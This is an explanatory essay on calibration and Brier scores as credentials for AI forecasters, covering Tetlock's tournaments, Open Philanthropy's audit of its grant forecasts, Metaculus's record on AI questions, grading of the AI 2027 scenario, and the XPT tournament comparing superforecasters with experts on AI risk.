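# Calibration as a credential in AI forecasting and the debate over AI timelines

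## What is calibration, and how did it become a reason to trust a forecaster?

Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 days and rain falls on about 70 of them, those forecasts are calibrated. Meteorologists and psychologists have measured calibration for decades, and it has also become a credential among people who forecast artificial intelligence. These forecasters disagree about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, will arrive, and about whether AI will kill everyone this century. No one can score those forecasts yet, but a forecaster can show a track record of past forecasts on other questions, scored together.

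### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

To check calibration, a scorer groups all the forecasts near 70%, counts how many of those events happened, and does the same for every other level of confidence. Calibration does not measure how informative the forecasts were. That depends on resolution, which is how far a forecaster's probabilities separate events that happen from events that do not.

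The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, reflects both calibration and how well a forecaster distinguishes events that happen from those that don't. For each forecast, the scorer subtracts the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) from the stated probability and squares the difference. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

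Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, uses an imaginary stock market to show why calibration alone is a weak skill. Individual shares rise and fall in this market, but its total value stays the same and trading is free. A forecaster picks shares at random and gives each a 50% chance of rising. About half of them rise, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but has zero resolution and a Brier score of 0.25, knows nothing about any company, and will make no money. A rival sorts the same shares into two halves, one that rises 80% of the time and one that rises 20% of the time, and states those probabilities. The rival is equally well calibrated, but has a better Brier score of 0.16 and can make a lot of money.

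A badly calibrated forecaster can even be much more useful than a perfectly calibrated one. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, imagine a place where it rains every second day. A forecaster who always says 50% has perfect calibration in the long run and a Brier score of 0.25. Another says 75% before each wet day and 25% before each dry one. This forecaster is badly calibrated, since the true frequencies are 100% and 0%, but gets a better Brier score of 0.0625 by distinguishing wet days from dry ones.

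Foster and Hart also draw on a result that Foster and Rakesh Vohra published in 1998, which shows that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run whatever the weather does. The procedure chooses forecasts partly at random and requires no meteorology. A forecaster can also correct existing forecasts by relabelling them. For example, if it rained on only 40% of the days marked 70%, the forecaster can change the label to 40%. Foster and Hart prove that a simple method can make this kind of correction as forecasts are issued, without hindsight. However, relabelling doesn't make the forecasts better at separating wet days from dry ones. Foster and Hart conclude that anyone testing for expertise should use the Brier score.

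A forecaster with something to gain can also pass a calibration test while withholding information. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) proves this in a model where the expert's audience checks only calibration. For example, an adviser might know that half of the projects on a list have a 90% chance of success and the other half a 10% chance, but announce 50% for every one. About half of the projects should succeed, so the forecasts are calibrated, but they don't help the client choose which projects to back.

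### From reputation to scores

The psychologist Philip Tetlock did more than anyone to make scored forecasts a test of authority. In EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, he traced the work to 1984, when American liberals and conservatives were arguing about where the Soviet Union was heading. Neither side foresaw Gorbachev's reforms, but both could explain them afterwards. Tetlock began collecting predictions that could be proved wrong. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that by 2005 he had about 29,000 predictions from 284 subject-matter experts, whom he had to promise anonymity. Tetlock told EA Global that when the experts were 85% confident, they were right roughly 65% to 70% of the time. He added that he never thought experts were useless, only that they know less about the future than they believe.

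The next contest had public winners. From 2011, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, had five research programmes compete to produce the most accurate probabilities on questions such as oil prices, leadership changes in Zimbabwe and clashes in the East China Sea. All five answered the same questions and were judged by their Brier scores. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran the winning entry, the Good Judgment Project, with thousands of volunteers. Each year they put the top 2% of their forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. Tetlock and colleagues report that these teams beat every rival programme and did not fall back towards the average the following year, as they would have if they had just been lucky.

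Individual superforecasters were less stable than the teams. About 70% of them kept their status from one year to the next, according to Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. That is still far more than luck would explain. In his Slate Star Codex review of Tetlock's popular book *Superforecasting*, Scott Alexander objected that the data do not show the distinct kind of person the word "superforecaster" suggests, and that Tetlock had simply named the top two percent of forecasters. The project's victory also owed a good deal to statistics. Tetlock and colleagues credit recruiting and retaining better forecasters with roughly 10% of its advantage over the other programmes. Their method of pooling many forecasts and pushing the result towards 0 or 1 improved on a plain average by 35%, a gain that a single superforecaster cannot provide.

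Tetlock and his co-authors wanted to do more than win tournaments. They wanted to use them to settle policy disputes, by showing which side's probabilities had come closer to reality and pressing the losers to think again. People who worked on AI forecasting saw that this could be useful. In his 2019 summary for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that the tournament data help people make better predictions and decide whose predictions to trust. He cautioned that the questions mostly concerned geopolitical events less than a year away, so the research "does not directly tell us anything" about the events that interested AI Impacts. He still thought the habits behind good scores looked like general truth-finding skills, since forecasters who did well on some of the tournament's varied questions tended to do well on others.

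Superforecasters have since become a standard for judging AI forecasters. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the best specialised AI systems score 68.8 on ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of human and AI forecasts, while superforecasters score 68.9, although the two groups answered different sets of questions.

### An AI funder adopts the standard

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grantmaker that funds a great deal of work on AI risk, and it began applying these ideas to its own staff early. Muehlhauser (2016) explained why in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*. Grant decisions rest on subjective judgements. Some concern the near future, such as a 20% chance that a particular campaign succeeds. Others, especially in the funder's work on advanced AI, concern the more distant future, such as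 Muehlhauser's example of a 10% chance that a certain technology would exist within 20 years.

Calibration was the natural place to start because people can learn it quickly. Untrained people are usually overconfident, so statements they make with 90% confidence might be true only 70% of the time. In calibration training, they answer hundreds of factual questions, attach a probability to each answer and look at the results. Someone who finds that their "80% sure" answers were right 65% of the time starts saying 65%. Muehlhauser sat in on a session run by Hubbard Decision Research with two newcomers who began grossly overconfident and were perfectly calibrated by the last set of questions. The firm's founder, Doug Hubbard, reports that 80% of trainees get there within a few hours, but his firm sells the training and the figures concern trivia questions. Based on his own data and at least one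 trial without random assignment, Hubbard also claims that the training predicts later success at real forecasts.

Open Philanthropy paid developers to build a calibration training app for its staff and the public. It encouraged staff to enter prediction markets and tournaments, and began attaching forecasts to its grants. Muehlhauser warned in the same post that calibration is not sufficient for good forecasting, giving the example of someone who answers "True, with 50% confidence" to everything.

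By 2022 the grant forecasts had become routine. The internal write-up for each grant had an optional table where the investigator could enter predictions, each with a confidence level and a date. After the grant was approved, the predictions went into a database, and the investigator later marked each one true or false, usually when the grant came up for renewal. The software then drew a calibration dashboard for every investigator and team. For each band of confidence, it plotted the share of predictions that came true against the share expected at that confidence level, with a bar showing how uncertain the result was given the number of predictions.

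In typical internal forecasts, Open Philanthropy gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in two more European countries by 2018, or an 80% chance that it would want to renew a grant. None of the seven examples that Prieto published is about AI progress. For forecasts about AI progress, Open Philanthropy commissioned questions from Metaculus, an outside forecasting platform.

The funder made its first forecasting grants in 2015. Its grantees include Tetlock, the Forecasting Research Institute (which Tetlock co-founded) and Metaculus. In 2024 it made forecasting a separate cause area, and Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting* page came to list 31 grants worth more than $44 million. In February 2026, Coefficient Giving announced on its *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting tools that the Forecasting Fund was winding down, and the fund has been inactive since 30 March. Coefficient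 Giving still makes what it considers key forecasting grants through other funds, including its fund for transformative AI, and its grantmakers still often predict how their own grants will turn out.

Some people close to the funder think even this is too generous. *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a former number one on the prediction site Manifold, argues that effective altruists have put nearly $100 million into forecasting with no tangible results. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that its research had informed important decisions, many of them confidential. The critic mentions the Manifold ranking to show that the argument goes against self-interest, since a strong record is a credential that brings more status if people find forecasting useful.

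### The 2022 audit

Open Philanthropy is unusual in having published its own results. Prieto counted 2,850 predictions as of 16 March 2022. Of these, 1,345 had come due, and staff had marked 743 of them true or false.

| Stated probability | Came true | Total | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 5 | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 10 | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 20 | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 24 | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 69 | 151 | 46% |
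| 50–60% | 64 | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 86 | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 65 | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 34 | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 5 | 8 | 63% |

The shares rise roughly as they should, and Prieto calls the organisation reasonably well calibrated except for overconfidence above 90%. Only eight predictions were in that range, and three of them failed. (Forecasts of exactly 90% are counted in the row above.) By the method Prieto uses for the error bars, these results are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 83%. The staff were therefore probably overconfident when they felt nearly certain, but eight predictions are too few to show by how much. Outcomes in the 10–20% and 70–80% rows were also less extreme than the forecasts, which suggests mild overconfidence across the whole range.

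The average Brier score was 0.217, against 0.25 for saying 50% every time. A standard formula divides the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error + base-rate uncertainty − resolution

Base-rate uncertainty measures how hard the questions are for someone who knows only how often such events happen overall. Here 382 of the 743 predictions came true, or 51%, and 0.51 × 0.49 is about 0.250. Prieto puts resolution at 0.037. Calibration error must then be about 0.004:

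0.217 ≈ 0.004 + 0.250 − 0.037

A calibration error of 0.004 is good. It means that the stated probabilities were typically off by about six percentage points. The staff's resolution was 0.037, about 15% of the maximum possible 0.25. A forecaster would get the same resolution by dividing events into two equal groups, one in which 69% of the events happened and one in which 31% did. The staff were honest about how uncertain they were, and they gave just over half of the scored predictions a probability between 40% and 70%.

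Prieto repeats Muehlhauser's explanation that people can become calibrated by reflecting on the limits of what they know, but resolution requires research on the topic, and grant investigators mostly spent seconds or minutes on each forecast. Prieto doubted that more effort would be worthwhile, since calibration alone is fairly useful for decisions and takes much less work.

The questions may also explain the low resolution. No forecaster can achieve any resolution on fair coin tosses, and investigators who write their own questions may be drawn to ones that could go either way. A tournament gets around this problem by giving everyone the same questions, so their scores can be compared. The grant forecasts had no such comparison. Prieto mentions that untrained first-year volunteers in the Good Judgment Project scored about 0.21, but they answered very different questions and could update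 their answers.

Prieto lists other weaknesses. The person who wrote a prediction usually scored it too, and could have chosen easy events or scored ambiguous results generously, perhaps without noticing. Of the predictions that had come due, 45% were unscored because staff had not yet assessed them or because they were too vague or laborious to judge, and these are unlikely to be a random sample. Prieto also formed every hypothesis after looking at the data.

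The most surprising result is that forecasts with longer horizons were about as accurate as those with shorter ones. But about three quarters of the predictions looked less than three years ahead and only 13% looked four years or more, so the result is weak evidence about forecasts of AI decades ahead. Accuracy probably held up because an investigator can usually find something safe to predict about year five of a grant and leave the rest alone. Prieto's comparison with other records fits this explanation. On PredictionBook, where users choose what to forecast, scores also hold up or even improve at longer range, while in the Good Judgment Project, where outsiders set the questions, accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened. Muehlhauser's 2019 study of long-range forecasting and Tetlock's results over 25 years bear more directly on long-range accuracy.

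### What the credential certifies

A record like Open Philanthropy's shows that its forecasters' probabilities roughly match how often the predicted events happen. When one of them writes 70%, a colleague can read it as about 70%, without having to guess whether "likely" means 55% or 90%. This is useful to an organisation that must compare hundreds of uncertain grants, and few organisations have such a record. The record does not show that the forecasters know the subject well. Muehlhauser thought it plausible, as is commonly believed, that training improves calibration while domain expertise improves resolution, but he considered the evidence thin.

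Superforecasters can claim more than calibration, because they earned the title by getting better Brier scores than others who answered the same questions. Their records show knowledge about geopolitical events less than a year away, or at least a talent for acquiring it quickly.

AGI is harder to forecast than either case. The forecaster who gave every share a 50% chance of rising relied on the fact that half of all shares rise. AGI has never arrived, so there is no such base rate that a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject could use to stay calibrated.

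## How well have Metaculus and well-known timeline forecasters predicted AI?

Thousands of people use Metaculus to put probabilities on questions about science, politics and technology. One of its most-cited questions is when AGI will arrive. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* cites the platform's record on other subjects as a reason to trust its forecasts. Metaculus' combined forecast reached the 99.5th percentile in a large prediction contest in 2023 and the 97.7th in 2024, and the company describes it as well calibrated. Its record on AI is weaker, and people have argued since 2021 about how much weaker.

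### How the Community Prediction works

The combined forecast, called the Community Prediction, is a median of users' forecasts, weighted towards recent ones. Metaculus numbers the active forecasts from oldest to newest and gives number n a weight proportional to e^√n. With 100 forecasters, the newest forecast counts about 19 times as much as the fiftieth. Anyone can take part, but Metaculus excludes bots' forecasts by default. Until November 2024 it ran a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to users with good records and pushed the result towards 0 or 1.

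Metaculus's public track record page shows the average Brier score and a calibration plot like those on Open Philanthropy's dashboards. A perfectly calibrated crowd's forecasts would fall on the plot's diagonal. Visitors can filter the questions by subject and choose when in a question's life to score the forecasts. By default, the page scores the forecast that stood when the question resolved, when the answer is often nearly obvious. For questions resolved by mid-March 2023, the Community Prediction scored about 0.09 by that method and 0.126 when averaged over the whole time each question was open. The newest scores in Metaculus's FAQ, for questions that resolved in 2021, are 0.108 for the Community Prediction and 0.107 for the Metaculus Prediction.

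These averages hide large differences between subjects. On the AI questions in the same 2023 data, the Community Prediction's whole-life score was 0.237, barely better than saying 50% every time. AI forecasts were also worse the earlier people made them:

| Time before the answer | Community Prediction, all questions | Community Prediction, AI questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.112 (1,463 questions) | 0.205 (40 questions) |
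| 6 months | 0.127 (777) | 0.240 (21) |
| 1 year | 0.145 (334) | 0.254 (13) |

Each row covers a different set of questions, and 13 questions is a tiny sample. Still, the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.107 on AI questions a year ahead. If the gap between it and the plain median is real, some users knew a lot about AI but their forecasts had little effect on the median.

### The dispute over the AI questions

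By July 2021, 64 AI questions with some bearing on the speed or safety of AI progress had resolved. Of these, 41 were yes/no questions, 16 asked for a number and 7 for a date. A quarter of the way through each question's life, the crowd's yes/no forecasts scored about 0.203, almost exactly the expected score for a perfectly calibrated crowd giving the same probabilities. But the crowd expected about 17 of the 41 developments to happen and only 11 did. If the questions were independent, that shortfall had a 2.5% chance of arising by luck.

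The numerical forecasts were overconfident. The crowd's middle 50% range should contain the answer about half the time, but it did so for only 2 of 16 questions. The answers split evenly between faster and slower progress than the crowd expected, so the crowd was not biased towards short or long timelines. All the yes/no questions ran for less than a year, with a median of 77 days.

The harsher criticism came in March 2023, when someone noticed the community's score of 0.237 on the track record page and wrote that its AI forecasts were close to random. About 37% of the events in that sample had happened, so a forecast of 37% every time would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the community, though choosing that figure would have required hindsight. The critic also pointed out that the Metaculus Prediction did much better, at 0.168.

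Metaculus replied that the 0.237 came from a small subset of its AI questions. It counted 64 resolved yes/no questions (not the same 64 as in the 2021 set), with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users. The Community Prediction scored 0.207 on these questions, and the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.182. Metaculus argued that 0.207 is respectable on hard questions, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score worse on average when the right probability is between about 30% and 70%.

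Metaculus backed this up with a simulation. It assumed that each of the 64 events would happen with the average probability the crowd had given it, drew outcomes at random, scored the crowd against them and repeated this many times. Even though the crowd's forecasts were perfectly calibrated by construction in this simulation, they scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

The simulation is a good answer to the claim that 0.207 proves miscalibration. Metaculus also used it to answer the claim that its forecasts were "near chance", but it doesn't answer that one, because a crowd that said 50% to everything could pass the same test while knowing nothing, like the forecaster who picked shares at random. The evidence against "near chance" is that 0.207 would be hard to reach by luck.

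### What 64 questions can establish

Suppose, for simplicity, that the crowd picks the likelier side of every question and gives it 70%. Each correct pick then scores 0.09 and each wrong one 0.49, so an average score of 0.207 means the crowd was right on about 45 of 64 questions. Someone guessing by coin toss would do that well about once in a thousand attempts, so we can rule out coin tossing.

Someone who always leans towards "no" is harder to rule out. If 37% of the events happen, as in the critic's smaller sample, this person would be right about 41 times on average, and at least 45 times about one time in six. The 64 questions are also too few to measure calibration precisely. Being right 45 times out of 64 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 58% to 80%, so the crowd's "70%" might mean 60% or 80%. The real uncertainty is even larger because AI questions tend to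 have correlated outcomes, since one strong new model can settle several of them.

Metaculus had better evidence from 88 questions that asked for a number or a date. It scored these with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which averages the Brier scores of all the implied forecasts that "the answer will be below x". The Community Prediction scored 0.096, better than the 0.172 for a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the question's range, and Metaculus put the chance of doing so well by luck below 0.1%. An even spread is easy to beat, though, because it gives values that no informed person expects as much probability as likely ones. In the discussion under the post, Metaculus's analyst added that the crowd had been overconfident on the AI questions it got most wrong.

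The 111 questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019 were more demanding. They carried prize money and had horizons from six months to more than six years, and 69 had resolved clearly by June 2023. On a logarithmic score, where higher is better and a forecast that spreads probability evenly across the possible range gets 0, the Metaculus Prediction averaged 0.70. Its average for all numerical and date questions on the site was 2.17. About 70% of the forecasts beat the even spread. A Metaculus researcher objected that this percentage sounds worse than it is, because even a forecast that gives the exact odds for the sum of two dice beats an even spread on only two throws in three. Many of the questions had also closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual for the site.

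The 69 forecasts showed no overall bias towards fast or slow progress, but only because two errors cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated scores on AI benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do) and overestimated supercomputing power and the number of research papers. To judge a forecast of AGI by this record, readers have to decide which of these subjects AGI most resembles. Metaculus's AI category includes questions about model capabilities, export bans and the popularity of research fields, and the company concedes that a good record across the category does not guarantee accuracy on any particular question.

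### The moving AGI date

Metaculus has two questions on the arrival of AGI, with different tests. As the Longterm Wiki summarises the stricter one, the AI must:

- pass a very hard Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent;
- score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on MMLU, a benchmark of academic knowledge;
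- solve 90% of the problems in APPS, a coding benchmark, at the first attempt.

A system that surpassed every human mathematician would still fail if it couldn't build the car. The other question, on "weakly general" AI, requires no robotics, but a single system must pass all the tests. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, these include solving the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam from images and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

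In early 2020, the Metaculus crowd expected weakly general AI in 2050. Its forecast later moved to October 2042, and about a year after that to January 2026. That month passed with the question still open, and by late October 2026 the median was 3 September 2027. The lower quartile was 23 September 2026, so the crowd was placing about a quarter of its probability on dates that had already passed. Some users may not have updated old forecasts, and others may think an existing system qualifies.

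The stricter Metaculus question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened in August 2020. In February 2025, its median was April 2030, with a middle 50% range from October 2026 to April 2038. By late October 2026, the median was 8 November 2030 and the range ran from March 2028 to October 2036. Over those 20 months, the median moved seven months later and forecasters became somewhat more certain.

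A move from 2050 to 2026 looks like bad forecasting, and there is a real principle behind the suspicion. Take a fixed event, such as AGI before 2035. If a forecaster says 30% today but expects to say 50% next year, they already have reason to say 50% now. For a calibrated forecaster:

probability today = average of the probabilities they might state tomorrow

Anyone whose probabilities rise predictably is ignoring something they already know. This applies to the probability of a fixed event, not to the median date that Metaculus displays. Each year without AGI rules out the earliest dates in the forecast, so the median can move later without anyone having made a mistake.

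Even for a fixed event, one steady rise in a forecast is weak evidence of bias. Every forecast has to move eventually, because the probability ends at 0% or 100%. One in ten of a calibrated forecaster's 10% forecasts will rise to 100%, often in steps that look like a trend afterwards, and up to one in five will reach 50% at some point. The shift towards earlier AGI may be one of those cases, or it may come from a habit of underestimating AI.

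A test can separate the two explanations, but it needs many independent questions. The uncertainty of a forecast with probability p can be measured as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at certainty. For a calibrated forecaster, the squared changes in p should on average add up to the fall in uncertainty. The squared changes are too small if forecasters creep in one direction and too large if they overreact. For 199 Metaculus AI questions in March 2023, the squared changes in the second half of each question's life averaged 0.022, against a fall in uncertainty of 0.014. If anything, this hints at overreaction, but luck could easily explain the gap.

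### AI 2027 and its authors

Some individual forecasters also cite their records when arguing about timelines. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. It lists "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed it, along with trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had summarised the tournament evidence for AI Impacts in 2019. In a note added later, he and his co-authors explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

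In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated how fast each measurable quantity had moved compared with their scenario, which they wrote so that people could check it. In February 2026 they put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised this to about 75% with more data. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Counting every prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84% on the February data, but they consider that a worse indicator. At 65% of the predicted pace, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months, and the rise to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029.

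By November 2026, AI's estimated contribution to the speed of AI progress had overtaken the *AI 2027* scenario. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, so the lead is uncertain.

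The authors' own dates have also moved, though no one can score the new forecasts yet. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They gave faster progress in AI coding as the main reason, and pointed out that they had said they would update in both directions. Their timelines shortened slightly again in August. In November all of them predicted that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed things down.

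### The AI Digest survey for 2025

A survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, allows a fairer comparison because everyone answered the same questions in advance. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*. The 421 respondents came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes.

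| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
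| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, with Cybench the main exception. Some were easier because OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath score to 24% around the time of the survey, and the organisers updated the starting values several weeks after launch. The largest error was in revenue, which forecasters underestimated. The $4.7 billion starting figure was already out of date, but tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would still have given only $19 billion.

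Survey respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose, giving the median forecasts a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone, though.

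Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Many people with long timelines accept that benchmark scores will rise sharply but doubt that the scores mean much for real work, so a year of benchmark results can't settle their disagreement with people who expect AGI soon.

### Scenarios, scores and selection

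A scenario that turns out well is weaker evidence of calibration than a scored set of probabilities. Probabilities can be scored by arithmetic once the outcomes are known, but someone grading a scenario has to decide which sentences count as predictions and how close is close enough. The State of AI Report, which ends each year with about ten predictions, has graded 69 of them and counts 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. This openness is admirable, but without probabilities no one can tell whether 48% full hits is good. It would show excellent calibration if the authors had thought each prediction 50% likely, and severe overconfidence if they had thought each one 80% likely. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* has the same problem in grading another well-known essay, which predicted AGI by 2027. It finds three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open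 and two too early to call.

A detailed story can still deserve credit, because describing a sequence of developments correctly is harder than getting one yes/no question right, and specific stories are easier for critics to attack. But the amount of credit is hard to judge when the author never said how likely the alternatives were.

Forecasters can also become well known through luck. If 1,000 people publish stories about AI and each has a 1% chance of matching events by luck, about ten will look prescient, and few readers will remember the other 990. People with similar views also tend to succeed together. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that most groups had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months, so many people would have looked perceptive at once just by leaning towards fast progress.

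The AI Digest survey partly avoids this problem because it kept all 421 entries, including the bad ones. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting, came third, and Peter Wildeford, a regular top forecaster, came 14th. Cotra's review on the blog Planned Obsolescence also reported that the forecasts were somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too low on revenue. One high finish could be luck, but AI Digest has since opened a survey for 2026, and a second high finish by the same people would be much harder to explain that way.

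## What happened when superforecasters and experts were compared on AI?

The Forecasting Research Institute has compared superforecasters and experts most directly. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants forecast threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, who had earned the title on short-run questions, mostly about geopolitics. The other 80 were experts, 32 in AI and the rest in biological, nuclear, climate or general existential risk.

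### How the tournament worked

Earlier that year, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good early signs of long-run outcomes are hard to find. The XPT tried to compensate with long discussions and unusual rewards.

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so the two groups could argue directly. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants wrote about five million words explaining their reasoning.

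The institute paid for persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. For dates after 2030, it couldn't wait for the answers, so it rewarded people for correctly predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast. This method is called reciprocal scoring, and the institute is still testing whether people who do well at it also make reliable long-range forecasts.

The tournament had 172 questions. Every participant estimated the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and answered a random selection of shorter-run questions. For the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, and extinction included any fall in the population below 5,000. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed the main results with Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast.

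| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | about 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The AI and nuclear rows show the views of specialists in those risks. Superforecasters and experts agreed on natural extinction, where millions of years of data provide a base rate, but disagreed where no such base rate exists. Their agreement on natural extinction is evidence against Karger's earlier idea that experts might simply give higher numbers for everything.

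The superforecasters and experts were closer on AI's capabilities than on its consequences. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, which the institute defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. But the experts saw a 25% chance that world economic output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters saw a 2% to 3% chance.

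A survey after the tournament also suggests that differing timelines explain only part of the gap. Participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%, so the experts' estimate was still six times as high.

Participants with low estimates expected regulation and alignment research (work on making AI systems act on human values) to limit the danger. They also argued that to wipe out humanity, an AI would have to hunt down people in remote places who posed no threat to it. Participants with high estimates expected faster progress and thought people would hand control to AI because it was so efficient.

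### Four months of argument

Few participants, even the most active, changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue that this would be puzzling if people weighed evidence like ideal statisticians, but is less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when they won't soon be proven wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

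Some participants have simpler explanations. By the time the two groups met, they had been working for months and many had lost energy. They also had dozens of topics to discuss, mostly in comment threads with strangers. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

In both groups, the people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. Superforecasters also made these predictions better than experts did. But this is weak support for the lower estimates. The superforecasters were better only at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with each other for years. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Reciprocal scoring also penalises anyone who holds an unusual view and assumes that others share it, even if the view is correct.

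The exact percentages may also depend on how the question was worded. When the institute surveyed the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% with one wording and 1 in 15 million with another that used odds and different examples. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject. Superforecasters and experts used the same format, so the wording is more likely to have distorted their estimates than to have created the gap between them.

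The experts in the XPT may not have been typical of their fields either. They were willing to spend months discussing human extinction, and about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement.

### A closer look at the disagreement

The institute tried again in April and May 2023, with only 22 people and one topic. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 "concerned" participants, all domain experts, and 11 "skeptics", nine of whom were superforecasters. They chose people who already disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap is little evidence of how experts and superforecasters differ in general. The study is more useful for tracing where the disagreement came from.

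Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

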